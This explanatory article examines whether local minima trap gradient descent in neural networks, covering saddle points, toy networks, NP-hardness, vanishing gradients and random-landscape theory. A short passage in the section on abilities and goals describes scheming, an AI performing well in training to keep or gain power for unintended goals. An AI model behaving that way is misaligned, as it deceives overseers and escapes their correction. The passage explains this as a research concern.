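# Do local minima limit what neural networks learn by gradient descent?

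## Gradient descent, minima and saddle points

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the search for values that make the function useful. Nearly all modern networks, including large language models, are trained by some form of gradient descent, which starts with random values and repeatedly makes the small change that reduces the error fastest. The method uses only local information, like a walker descending a mountain in thick fog by always taking the steepest way down. The walker can end up in a hollow, called a local minimum, that is far above the valley. If training regularly ended in such hollows, a network would never learn some abilities however long it trained, even if it were large enough to have them.

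### Loss and the gradient step

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers (the weights) and adds a constant to each result (the bias). Every layer except the last then passes the results through a fixed non-linear function. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a thousand biases. The parameter space is the set of all possible parameter settings, with one dimension per parameter.

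The loss is the number that training is meant to lower. It measures how badly the network does on its training data, usually as an average over the examples. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted and true values. For a language model, it is larger when the model gives less probability to the word that actually came next. With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters, so it can be treated as a height above each point in the parameter space. The surface formed by these heights is called the loss landscape. Drawings of it can show only two parameters.

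Write θ for the whole list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone increases. A small change δ in the parameters changes the loss by about ∇L(θ)·δ, and among all changes of a given length the one pointing directly against the gradient lowers the loss most. Gradient descent takes a small step that way:

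θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the training data, which is impractical for large datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a new small random sample at each step. The estimate is right on average but noisy, so an individual step may increase the loss. Most current training uses refinements such as Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter, but these also use local slopes.

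### Critical points

Where the gradient is zero, the step is zero too, and gradient descent stops. Such a parameter setting is a critical point. Slopes alone cannot tell what kind of point it is, because they are all nil there; the second derivatives have to decide. Near a critical point θ*,

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in each independent direction, positive where the surface bends up and negative where it bends down. If all of them are positive, every small move raises the loss and the point is a local minimum. If the signs are mixed, it is a saddle point: the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as at the top of a mountain pass.

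If the Hessian at a critical point has zero eigenvalues but no negative ones, the eigenvalues don't determine whether the point is a minimum. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give the example of x⁴/4, which has its minimum at x = 0 but no curvature there. The function x³ also has no curvature at x = 0, but it decreases to the left. A saddle like this, with a way down but no direction of negative curvature, is called degenerate, and it can delay training for much longer than an ordinary saddle.

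A global minimum is a parameter setting with the lowest loss the network can reach, and there may be many of them. A local minimum is a problem only if it is bad (papers often write "spurious"), meaning that no small change in the parameters lowers the loss, even though the loss is higher than at a global minimum. For example, take the loss (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, which has a single parameter x. It has two minima, at about x = −1.04 and x = 0.96, with a ridge between them near x = 0.08. The right-hand minimum is bad because the loss there is about 0.6 higher than at the left-hand one. Gradient descent with small steps that starts anywhere to the right of the ridge ends in the right-hand valley and stays there.

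A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. A local minimum, a saddle point, a gentle slope or a badly chosen learning rate can each cause one, so a flat training curve is weak evidence for any particular cause. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014), in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*, point out that the plateaus around saddle points can give the illusion of a local minimum.

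### A network with two parameters

The smallest network with more than one layer has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, and it leaves out the non-linear functions. The first layer multiplies x by a, the second multiplies the result by b, and the output is abx. Give it a single training example, input 1 with desired output 1, and the squared loss (with the customary factor of one half) is

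L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, use exactly this case as their opening example, since one can work out everything about it by hand. The slope with respect to a is (ab − 1)b and the slope with respect to b is (ab − 1)a, so one step of gradient descent is

a_new = a + ηb(1 − ab)
b_new = b + ηa(1 − ab)

Each parameter moves in proportion to the other. Both slopes are zero only if ab = 1 or a = b = 0.

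The loss is zero on the curve ab = 1, and a squared loss cannot be negative, so every point on the curve is a global minimum. The curve has two branches, one where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. Each branch is connected, because a can grow while b shrinks without changing the loss. The Hessian on the curve has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b², so the loss is flat along each branch and curves upwards across it. Any path between the branches crosses a line where a or b is zero, and the loss there is ½. The branches therefore lie in separate basins, which are connected regions of low loss bounded by higher loss. It does not matter which basin training ends in, because (a, b) and (−a, −b) compute the same function.

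At the origin the output is zero for every input, and the loss is ½. Changing a or b alone leaves their product at zero, so testing the parameters one at a time would not reveal a way to lower the loss. The Hessian there has zeros on its diagonal and −1 off it, which gives eigenvalues +1 and −1. The loss rises along a = −b = t, where it is ½(1 + t²)², and falls along a = b = t, where it is ½(1 − t²)² and reaches zero at t = 1. The origin is therefore a saddle point. Since it is the only critical point off the curve ab = 1, this network has no bad local minimum.

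Gradient descent can still end at the saddle. Adding and subtracting the two update rules gives

(a + b)_new = (a + b)(1 + η(1 − ab))
(a − b)_new = (a − b)(1 − η(1 − ab))

If training begins with a = −b, then a + b stays at zero while a − b shrinks. From (0.5, −0.5) with η = 0.1, the first step leads to (0.4375, −0.4375), and later steps continue along the same line towards the origin, where the loss settles at ½. The noise in SGD would not help, because every training example's gradient is a multiple of (b, a), which points along this line whenever (a, b) is on it.

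If the run instead starts a millionth away, at (0.5, −0.499999), the sum a + b begins at 0.000001 and grows by roughly 10% at each step. The loss drops from 0.78 to about 0.5 within 15 steps and then stays within 0.01 of 0.5 for more than a hundred steps, so at step 100 the network would appear to have converged. The sum reaches 1 around step 145, and the loss falls to about 0.001 some twenty steps later.

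The line a = −b has no area, so a starting point drawn at random from the plane has probability zero of lying on it. With steps of finite size, a few other starting points can jump onto the line, but they too form only curves. In the one-parameter loss above, by contrast, every starting point to the right of the ridge led to the bad minimum. A bad local minimum traps gradient descent from a whole region of starting points, whereas a saddle with a direction of negative curvature traps it only from a set that random initialisation misses, and merely slows it from other starting points.

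How much time? In the limit of very small steps, as Wendin and Altafini show, the loss falls at the rate 2(a² + b²)L, which is slow near the origin because a and b are both small there. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solve the equations for a start with a = b. The time for the product ab to go from u₀ to u is

t = ½ ln[ u(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u)) ]

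where one unit of time is 1/η steps. From 0.01 to 0.99 that comes to 4.6 units, and from a millionth to 0.99 it comes to 9.2. A start with a product ten thousand times smaller only doubles the wait. The delay grows with the logarithm of the starting size, and the resulting curve is S-shaped: a long stretch without visible progress, then a fast change.

The starting point also determines where on the curve training ends. With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant, so each run follows a hyperbola until it reaches ab = 1. A run from (2, 0.1) ends near (2.06, 0.49), and a run from (0.1, 2) ends near (0.49, 2.06). These two trained networks give the same output for every input, but larger networks trained from different starting points are not guaranteed to do so. The example is also an easy case because the network has no non-linear functions, so it does not rule out bad local minima in the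 networks people actually use.

### Four reasons for a missing ability

A bad local minimum is one of several possible explanations when a trained network lacks some ability. The toy network, which always multiplies its input x by a fixed number k = ab, can provide an example of each.

1. The network cannot represent the ability. Train kx to square its input, on the examples 1 → 1 and 2 → 4, and the best possible setting is k = 1.8, at which half the summed squared error is still 0.4. Training can reach that global minimum without difficulty, and the network still cannot square.
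2. Training cannot find it. Some parameter setting has the ability, but gradient descent does not get there from where it started, as happens with a = −b.
3. Nothing in the data or the objective rewards it. If every training example has input 0 and desired output 0, the loss is zero at every setting, and there is no slope to follow towards k = 1 or anything else.
4. The network learns it on the training cases, but it does not carry over to new ones. Suppose the true rule is that output equals input, but someone recorded the single training example wrongly as 1 → 1.3. Training drives k to 1.3 and the loss to zero, and the network then gets new inputs wrong by 30 per cent.

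Only the second reason involves local minima, and even there a saddle point, a plateau or stopping training early can have the same effect.

Jiao and colleagues formalise most of this by splitting a trained network's error into three parts. The approximation error is how far the best network of the given design falls short of the best possible predictor. The optimisation error is how far the training loss that the algorithm reached lies above the lowest that the design allows. The statistical error is how far the loss on a finite sample can stray from the expected loss on fresh data from the same source. The trained network's expected shortfall from the best possible predictor is at most the sum of the first two errors plus twice the third. These errors match the first, second and fourth reasons, although the fourth reason is wider because new cases may come from a different source. The third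 reason has no matching term because the split takes the loss and the source of the data as given. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also separates what a network can represent, what training finds and what generalises, and counts alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) among the topics that raise questions beyond those three.

A high training loss on the examples that require the ability suggests the first or second reason, and a low loss suggests the third or fourth. Those examples should be checked separately, because a low average loss can hide failure on rare cases. Telling the first reason from the second is harder. The surest way is to find a parameter setting with lower loss, either by building it by hand or through another training run, because this proves that the network had the capacity and that the original training failed to find a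 better setting.

### Abilities and goals

Whether local minima limit what networks learn is two questions. One is what a network can learn to do, which depends on whether some setting of its weights gives it the ability and whether training reaches that setting. If the ability helps the network fit the training data, the loss is a reasonable guide to whether the network can learn it.

The other question is which goals a system comes to pursue, and the loss is a much poorer guide to that. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and output k₁x₁ + k₂x₂, and is trained only on examples in which the two inputs are equal and the desired output equals both. Every setting with k₁ + k₂ = 1 then has zero loss. One such setting uses only the first input, another uses only the second, and the rest mix them. Their outputs differ only when the inputs differ, which never happened in training. Similarly,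 if what the user wants always matches what earns approval in training, the loss doesn't show which of the two the system pursues. In the extreme case that worries some researchers, the system is scheming, which means it performs well in training as a way to keep or gain power for goals that training was not meant to produce.

Even if a network had no bad local minima and always reached the lowest possible loss, it could therefore still learn an unintended goal. If a system with an unintended goal has the same loss as one with the intended goal, gradient descent has no slope to follow from the first to the second. If its loss is slightly higher, local minima matter again, because the system keeps the unintended goal unless a downhill path leads away from it.

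## The case that training gets trapped

The two-parameter network has no bad local minimum, but other small networks do. People who think training gets trapped can point to a single neuron for which almost every starting point leads to a bad minimum, and to a proof that probably no efficient method, with or without gradients, can train even a three-unit network on every set of examples. Success on small problems does not reassure them, because the number of bad minima can multiply as the problem grows.

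### Hill-climbing and its critics

The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1958, adds up weighted evidence from a set of fixed detectors and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Learning changes only the weights. A theorem guarantees that the learning rule eventually finds correct weights if they exist. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) thought this guarantee meant little, because a real machine has finitely many settings and one that tried them all would also find the right one eventually. They cared about speed, and showed that for some geometric patterns the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the image. They wrote that the perceptron experiments of the 1960s usually went well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that larger machines or longer runs seldom helped much.

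The perceptron rule cannot get stuck when correct weights exist, so none of this was about local minima. They became an issue with hidden units, which sit between input and output and have their own weights to learn. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made back-propagation famous as an efficient way to compute the gradient for such networks. In a longer account, *Learning Internal Representations* (1986), they conceded that hidden units have no learning rule as powerful as the perceptron's, but found that in practice networks "very rarely" got stuck in minima much worse than the global one. They had seen this happen only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and argued that a few more connections provide paths around the barriers.

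Their evidence came from small problems. One network with two hidden units learned to detect mirror symmetry in six binary inputs after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible input patterns. Another trained on 100 of the 104 facts in a pair of family trees and then got the other four right. Minsky and Papert more or less accepted such results but asked what happens at a larger scale. According to Liu's guide to their book, they reissued it in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue because they felt that people had missed its lesson and that history was repeating itself. They saw back-propagation as another kind of hill-climbing (gradient descent with the landscape turned upside down), so the old question about scale applied to it too.

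In the 1990s and 2000s many researchers avoided the problem by choosing methods with a convex loss, the best known being support vector machines. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its surface never runs below the surface, and then every local minimum is global. Researchers who ran a convex method to the end and got a poor result knew that the search was not to blame, whereas with a neural network they could not be sure. Neural network research "died again" after the late 1980s, as Bottou (2017) puts it in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, and reappeared two decades later as deep learning. Local minima were hardly the only reason for the decline, since researchers also had slow computers and little data.

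### One neuron with exponentially many minima

In the mid-1990s, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth gave the worry that training gets trapped a precise form in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*. Their neuron passes a weighted sum of its inputs through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The error is the squared loss summed over the examples.

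Two training examples are enough to create a local minimum that traps gradient descent. Suppose a logistic neuron has one input and one weight w, and should output 0.55 for the input 10 and 0.25 for the input 0.7. A weight of about 0.02 fits the first example, and a weight of about −1.57 fits the second. The error is lowest near w = 0.013, where it is 0.064, but there is another minimum at w = −1.57, with an error of 0.30. At that second minimum, the neuron's output for the input 10 is about 0.00000015, so far out in the flat tail of the logistic function that a small change in w hardly alters it. The slope of the error there depends almost entirely on the second example, which already fits. Gradient descent with small steps ends in this worse minimum if it starts anywhere below about w = −0.53, where the error peaks between the two minima.

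The general construction repeats this trick. Auer and colleagues give all the examples the same desired output but inputs of very different sizes. An example with a huge input produces an error curve with a narrow valley close to w = 0 that is flat further out, so it leaves the valleys of the other examples intact. Each further example has a much larger input than the last and adds another valley, so n examples produce n minima.

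To extend this to d inputs, they make all but one of the inputs zero in every example. Each weight then has its own examples, the total error is a sum of d one-weight errors, and any combination of one-weight minima is a minimum of the whole. If the n examples are shared equally among the inputs, that makes

(n/d)ᵈ

minima, with n/d rounded down. Ten examples with two inputs give 25. A hundred examples with 20 inputs give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

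Having many minima is a problem only if some are worse than others and random starting points lead to the bad ones. Copying the two-example problem above onto 20 separate inputs gives 40 examples, and the neuron then has about a million minima. Only one is global, because every weight has to be in its better valley. If the initial weights come from a standard normal distribution, each has a 70% chance of starting to the right of its ridge, and the chance that all 20 do is less than one in a thousand. Safran and Shamir proved more generally in 2016 that, for data like these, the probability of avoiding a bad basin at the start shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They summarise this result in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017).

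How much should this worry someone with ordinary data? The construction needs examples that the neuron cannot fit. Auer and colleagues prove that if some weights fit every example exactly, then under mild assumptions a single neuron has no bad minimum at all. The construction also needs an error that levels off when the output is badly wrong, and a different loss cures that. For any smooth, increasing output function φ they define a "matching" loss, which in the logistic case is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. An example with inputs x then contributes a curvature of

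φ′(w·x)(v·x)²

in the direction v. This is never negative, so the loss is convex. With cross-entropy the two examples above have a single minimum, again near w = 0.013. At w = −1.57 the example with input 10 now contributes a slope of about 5.5 towards it, where the squared error gave about two millionths.

These traps come from a mismatch between the loss and the output function, and few people would choose that pairing today. Fixing the mismatch is not enough for deeper networks, because a hidden layer generally makes the training problem non-convex whatever the loss. Auer and colleagues did not settle whether any natural data produce exponentially many minima.

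### A unit that switches off

Most modern networks have replaced the logistic function in their hidden layers, often with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z): it passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The smallest possible trap needs only one such unit. Let the output be max(0, wx), with a single training example x = 1, y = 1, and let the loss be

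L(w) = ½(max(0, w) − 1)²

At w = 1 the loss is zero. At w = −1 the unit outputs 0, the loss is ½, and the slope is zero because the output stays 0 for every nearby w. Gradient descent started there never moves. The same is true of every negative w, so half of all starting points fail if positive and negative weights are equally likely. Noise from SGD does not help, since a unit that outputs 0 for every example gets no gradient from any of them. Each of these points counts as a bad local minimum, although the loss around it is flat rather than rising.

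With a second unit, the output is max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). If training starts from w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 0.5, the loss is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. The slope with respect to w₁ is still zero, but the slope with respect to w₂ is −0.5, so w₂ grows to 1 and the loss falls to zero even though the first unit remains dead. Training now fails only if both weights start negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

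The rescue works because the task needs only one unit. Suppose instead that the network must output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. This takes two units, because a unit with a positive weight is off at x = −1 and a unit with a negative weight is off at x = 1. If the weights start at 0.3 and 0.2, both grow until they add up to 1, at 0.55 and 0.45. The network then fits x = 1 perfectly, but both units are off at x = −1, so it outputs 0 there and that example contributes no gradient. The loss stays at ½. With small random initial weights, half of all runs end like this, because the two weights have the same sign half the time. With ten units, whose initial weights are also small, training fails only if all ten weights have the same sign, which has a 1 in 512 chance.

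This fits what Rumelhart and colleagues reported about networks with just enough connections. It is also an easy case. Whether spare units remove bad minima from wider networks in general is a separate question, and the results on it are mixed.

### Three units and NP-completeness

Bad minima are a problem for methods that follow the slope. In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* gave a reason to doubt that a perfect alternative exists. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit is on if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. The question is whether any choice of weights and thresholds gets every training example right.

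A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for solving every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method. Blum and Rivest show that training their network is NP-complete by encoding another NP-complete problem, set splitting, as training data. The task in set splitting is to divide the elements of a set into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group.

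Blum and Rivest make one training example per element, with a 1 in that element's position, zeros elsewhere and the desired answer "no". Each subset becomes an example with a 1 for every member and the desired answer "yes", and the all-zero input is also a "yes". Six further examples, using three extra inputs, force the output unit, in effect, to answer "yes" only when both hidden units are on. Each element's example must therefore switch off at least one hidden unit, and which unit it switches off decides the element's group. If all the members of a subset switched off the same unit, their negative weights would add up and switch it off for the subset's example too, and the network would get that example wrong. Weights that fit the data therefore always give a valid split, and Blum and Rivest show that any valid split also gives weights that fit the data.

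For instance, with three elements and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the groups {2} and {1, 3} work. The matching hidden units have weights (3, −1, 3) and (−1, 3, −1), and each is on when its weighted sum exceeds −½. This case is easy to solve by hand, but no known method is always fast for large collections of subsets.

In one respect this result is stronger than a count of local minima, because it applies to every training algorithm. If no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, as most computer scientists believe, every algorithm will be slow or wrong on some sets of examples for this network. Accepting an imperfect fit doesn't always help. Blum and Rivest cite a proof by Stephen Judd that, for a different family of networks, getting even two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete. Smoother units don't remove the difficulty in general either. Abrahamsen and co-authors showed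 in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that getting a network's total error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is probably harder than anything in NP.

But worst-case hardness concerns only the hardest data anyone could supply. It doesn't establish how common such data are, and photographs and sentences are not built to encode set-splitting problems. (Some simple rules are hard for gradient descent even when the data encode no such problem. Parity is the standard example, but showing this takes a separate argument.) The result also holds the network fixed, and Blum and Rivest point out that another network or another encoding of the input might make the same data easy. In their example, the output unit computes "exactly one of the two hidden units is on", and training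 is again NP-complete, provided the inputs can take three values. Yet a single unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any data that this network can fit. This larger model is easier to train because linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

So the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all data, but predicting that training will fail on a particular problem requires evidence about that problem.

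### Why early deep networks failed to train

Before about 2010, networks with many layers often performed worse than shallow ones, even on the training data, although they could represent more functions. Their loss fell for a while and then levelled off at a high value, and restarting from different random weights tended to lead to another high value. Many researchers attributed this to local minima, which was a reasonable guess given the theory and the training curves.

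Sepp Hochreiter had identified a different cause in his 1991 thesis. In a chain of layers with one unit each, the gradient for the first weight includes a factor for each later layer, equal to that layer's weight times the slope of its output function. The slope of the logistic function is never more than ¼, so with weights of size 1, ten such layers shrink the gradient to at most a millionth of its size. The early weights then barely move from their random starting values, and the later layers receive inputs that training has hardly improved. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and it looks just like a local minimum if you only watch the training error. Changing the early weights could still reduce the error, but at any practical learning rate it would take millions of steps to make noticeable progress.

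In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues succeeded in training deep networks by first teaching each layer separately to model its own input, then running back-propagation on the whole network. One could take this as support for the trap view, on the grounds that pre-training put the network in a better basin, but the later remedies are harder to interpret that way.

One remedy was to choose the initial weights so that signals and gradients keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Networks of 10 or 15 logistic layers, long a standard example of failure, train well with plain back-propagation if the initial weights have a suitable average. Another remedy was the ReLU, whose slope is 1 whenever the unit is on. A third was the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The layer then computes x + f(x), and its factor in the product becomes 1 + f′(x). If f′ is ¼ in each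 of ten layers, the product is about 9 with residual connections and about a millionth without them. Computers also became roughly a million times faster between 1991 and 2015, which made slow descents practical.

These remedies all keep the gradient large enough for plain gradient descent to follow. None of them compares several minima or leaves one to look for a better one. The change to the initial weights is the clearest example, because it leaves the loss landscape unchanged, so the good settings that gradient descent then reaches must already have been there.

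Vanishing gradients explain why training became harder with depth and why it became easier when the per-layer factors multiplied to compute the gradient moved closer to 1. Local minima explain neither. A better starting point may still have helped by lying in a better basin, and ReLUs and residual connections may have removed bad minima from the landscape. These possibilities cannot be excluded in general, but the early failures no longer count as evidence for local minima unless someone shows, for a particular network, that no downhill path led out.

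The ease with which today's networks train is weak evidence about networks in general, because people kept the designs that trained well and dropped the others. Without careful initialisation and residual connections, a deep network may again fail to learn something it can represent. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They meant structure suited to the task, whereas residual connections help with almost any task, but they were right that adjusting the weights of an arbitrary network would not be enough.

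## The case that high dimension leaves a way down

Most of the traps in the previous section need only a few weights, whereas a large language model has billions. Many people think this difference in size removes the problem. A point is a local minimum only if no direction leads down from it, and with billions of directions it seems almost certain that at least one does.

The popular version of the argument assumes that the loss at a critical point is equally likely to curve up or down in each of N directions, and that the directions are independent. The point is then a minimum with probability 2⁻ᴺ. For N = 10, that is one in 1,024. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the probability written as a decimal would start with more than 50 billion zeros after the decimal point.

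This argument leaves out the dependence between a surface's curvatures. It also leaves out the height of the minima, which can't be inferred from the share of critical points that are minima. Even if that share is tiny, a large network may have so many critical points that it still has a great many minima. In a more careful version of the argument, from statistical physics, minima exist but nearly all of them are low.

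### From coin tosses to random matrices

The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and two dimensions are enough to show why they don't behave like coins. Suppose the Hessian has a and c on its diagonal and b in the other two places. If a and c are positive, the loss rises when either parameter changes alone. A minimum also needs ac > b², because otherwise some combined change lowers the loss. (At the origin of the two-parameter network, only a combined change did.)

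The standard model of a random symmetric matrix has normally distributed entries, with twice the variance on the diagonal. In two dimensions, both diagonal entries are positive a quarter of the time, but both eigenvalues are positive with probability (2 − √2)/4, or about 0.146. In three dimensions, all three eigenvalues are positive with probability about 0.025, compared with 0.125 for three fair coins all landing heads.

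For large N, Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, give the probability that all the eigenvalues are positive as roughly

exp(−(ln 3)/4 · N²) ≈ exp(−0.275 N²)

*Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* had already given the exponent. The derivation treats the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line. The charges repel each other, and a force pulls each of them towards zero, so they normally settle in a semicircular distribution with half on each side of zero. Making every eigenvalue positive is like putting a wall at zero and pushing all the charges to the right of it. The energy needed to crowd them together depends on the number of pairs, which grows as N².

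For N = 10 the formula gives about 10⁻¹². This is too high because the formula keeps only the leading term. A curve that Dean and Majumdar fitted to their simulations includes the smaller terms and gives about 10⁻¹⁴.

The Hessian at a critical point of a random function has a different distribution from matrices of this kind, and minima are far more common than such matrices would imply. If Hessians were matrices of this kind, minima would be much rarer than the coin-toss argument predicts.

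### Where a random function has its minima

Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied random Gaussian functions. These are smooth random landscapes in which the heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and nearby points tend to have similar heights. Their statistics are the same at every place and in every direction. Bray and Dean calculated the average number of critical points at each height and index, where the index is the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that are negative, so a minimum has index 0.

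Height and curvature are linked in these functions. Around a point far below the average height, the function probably rises, since it tends to return to its average further away. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are also correlated with each other, so all the curvatures can shift up or down together. The eigenvalues therefore keep their semicircular distribution, but it shifts to the right at low points and to the left at high ones. The index is the part of the semicircle to the left of zero.

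At the average height, half the directions at a typical critical point lead down. Below a threshold height, well under the average, typical critical points are minima. Bray and Dean's formula gives the index, the share of directions that lead down, as about 20% halfway from the average to the threshold. Nine-tenths of the way, the index is about 2%, which is nearly 20,000 directions in a million dimensions.

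Sliding the semicircle is much cheaper than squeezing it against a wall. Bray and Dean point out that the exp(−N²) law does not hold here for this reason, and their formulas imply that minima make up about e⁻ᴺ of all critical points. The three models compare as follows, to leading order:

| Model | Share of minima | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 2⁻ᴺ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³⁰ |
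| Critical points of a random Gaussian function | e⁻ᴺ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Random symmetric matrix | exp(−0.275 N²) | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹⁹³ |

Bray and Dean's results hold for very large N. *Expected number density of critical points of smooth Gaussian random fields* (2026) gives explicit formulas for the number and height of critical points in any dimension, for functions that are statistically the same in every direction.

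Most minima of a random Gaussian function lie close to one particular height, far below the average, and minima near the average height are exponentially rarer. How close typical minima are to the global minimum depends on the size of the region the function covers, because the lowest point gets lower as the region grows while the height of most minima stays the same. The result is often summarised as all the minima being nearly as low as the global one, which slightly overstates it.

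### Searching real networks for critical points

A neural network's loss is not drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, so measurements are needed to find out whether these results carry over. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) made what they believed was the first attempt in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*.

Gradient descent is no use for finding saddles, because it moves away from them. Dauphin and colleagues used Newton's method instead. At each step, this method estimates from the Hessian how the gradient changes nearby and jumps to the place where the gradient should be zero:

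δ = −H⁻¹∇L

The method can therefore end at a saddle as easily as at a minimum.

They kept the networks small so they could do these calculations exactly, and shrank the training images to 10 × 10 pixels. The images came from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half starting close to points that a network had passed through during training and half near weights chosen at random. For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 three-layer networks for 10 to 300 passes through the data, then started a search from the weights each had reached.

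On both datasets, the points they found lay along a rising curve, from few negative eigenvalues at low error to many at high error. The whole distribution of eigenvalues also shifted left as the error rose, as in Bray and Dean's functions. But the distribution was not a semicircle, and a large share of the eigenvalues were at or near zero.

Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddles, and the plateaus around them, were a bigger obstacle to training than local minima. Near a saddle, gradient descent moves along each curvature direction in proportion to the size of the curvature, so it moves slowly where the surface is nearly flat. Their remedy, the saddle-free Newton method, divides the gradient in each direction by the absolute value of the curvature. This speeds up movement in the flat directions and, unlike the plain Newton method, doesn't reverse movement in the downhill ones.

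They tried it on a network with seven hidden layers that learns to compress and reconstruct images of digits. SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. When they continued from the same point with the new method, the error fell to 0.57, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier result. A small recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time also stalled under SGD and improved sharply after the switch.

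### Networks as spin glasses

The experiments showed that networks resemble random functions but did not explain why. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to derive a random function from a network. They started from a ReLU network with a single output, which is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of its weights if every unit on the path is on. With H layers of weights, the output is a polynomial of degree H in the weights, whose terms switch on and off with the units.

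To turn this into something physicists had already solved, they made several assumptions:

- Each path has its own independent, normally distributed input. In a real network the same input feeds many paths.
- Every path is on with the same probability, whatever the input. In a real network the input and the weights decide which units are on.
- The network has far fewer distinct weights than connections, and they are spread evenly over the network. Other researchers had found that up to 95% of a large network's parameters can be redundant.
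- The average squared weight is fixed, which confines the weights to a sphere.

Apart from constants, the loss then becomes a sum of products of H weights with random coefficients. This sum is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. The size of the spin glass is Λ, the H-th root of the number of paths.

As Λ grows, nearly all the minima of this model fall within a narrow band of losses that starts at the global minimum. Critical points above the band are almost always saddles with many ways down. Inside the band, the lowest layer contains only minima, the next also has saddles with one way down, and so on. For H = 3, the top of the band works out to about 98.5% of the way from the average loss to the global minimum. With Λ = 1,000, the band contains several hundred thousand minima, to leading order. Gradient descent in this model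 gets trapped and would take exponentially long to reach the global minimum, but the loss where it gets trapped is nearly as low.

Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer on 10 × 10 MNIST images, at sizes from 25 to 500 hidden units. The final losses varied less between runs as the networks got larger, even after rescaling. Similarly, the smaller spin glasses they simulated got stuck in poor minima more often than the larger ones. In the 25-unit networks, only around 1% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative at the end of training. However, they compared losses on test images, while the theory is about training loss, and the correlation between the two in their data fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500. They conjectured that SGD reaches the low band but did not prove it.

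They described their assumptions as "possibly unrealistic". *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), which builds on the same model, goes further and notes that the assumptions are made for the sake of the analysis and do not hold. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer tries to derive exact links between spin glasses and neural networks, and uses spin glasses as a convenient test case for gradient descent in many dimensions.

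In the derivation, the desired outputs drop out of the formula or remain only in a constant, so the landscape is the same whatever the network has to learn. The model therefore cannot be used to distinguish tasks that are easy for gradient descent from tasks on which it fails.

### Getting away from a saddle

If the obstacles are mostly saddles, gradient descent still has to get past them. In the two-parameter network it does so from almost every starting point, because its distance from the saddle in the downhill direction grows by a roughly constant factor at each step. In general the factor is 1 + ηγ, where η is the step size and γ is the strength of the downward curvature.

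Lee and co-authors proved a general version of this in 2016. Suppose the loss is smooth, its curvature is bounded, and the learning rate is less than one divided by that bound. Then gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a saddle with a direction of negative curvature. The starting points that lead there form a set with zero volume, like the line a = −b in the two-parameter network. The theorem does not cover degenerate saddles or ReLU networks, whose kinks make the loss non-smooth. Practical learning rates are also often too large for it to apply.

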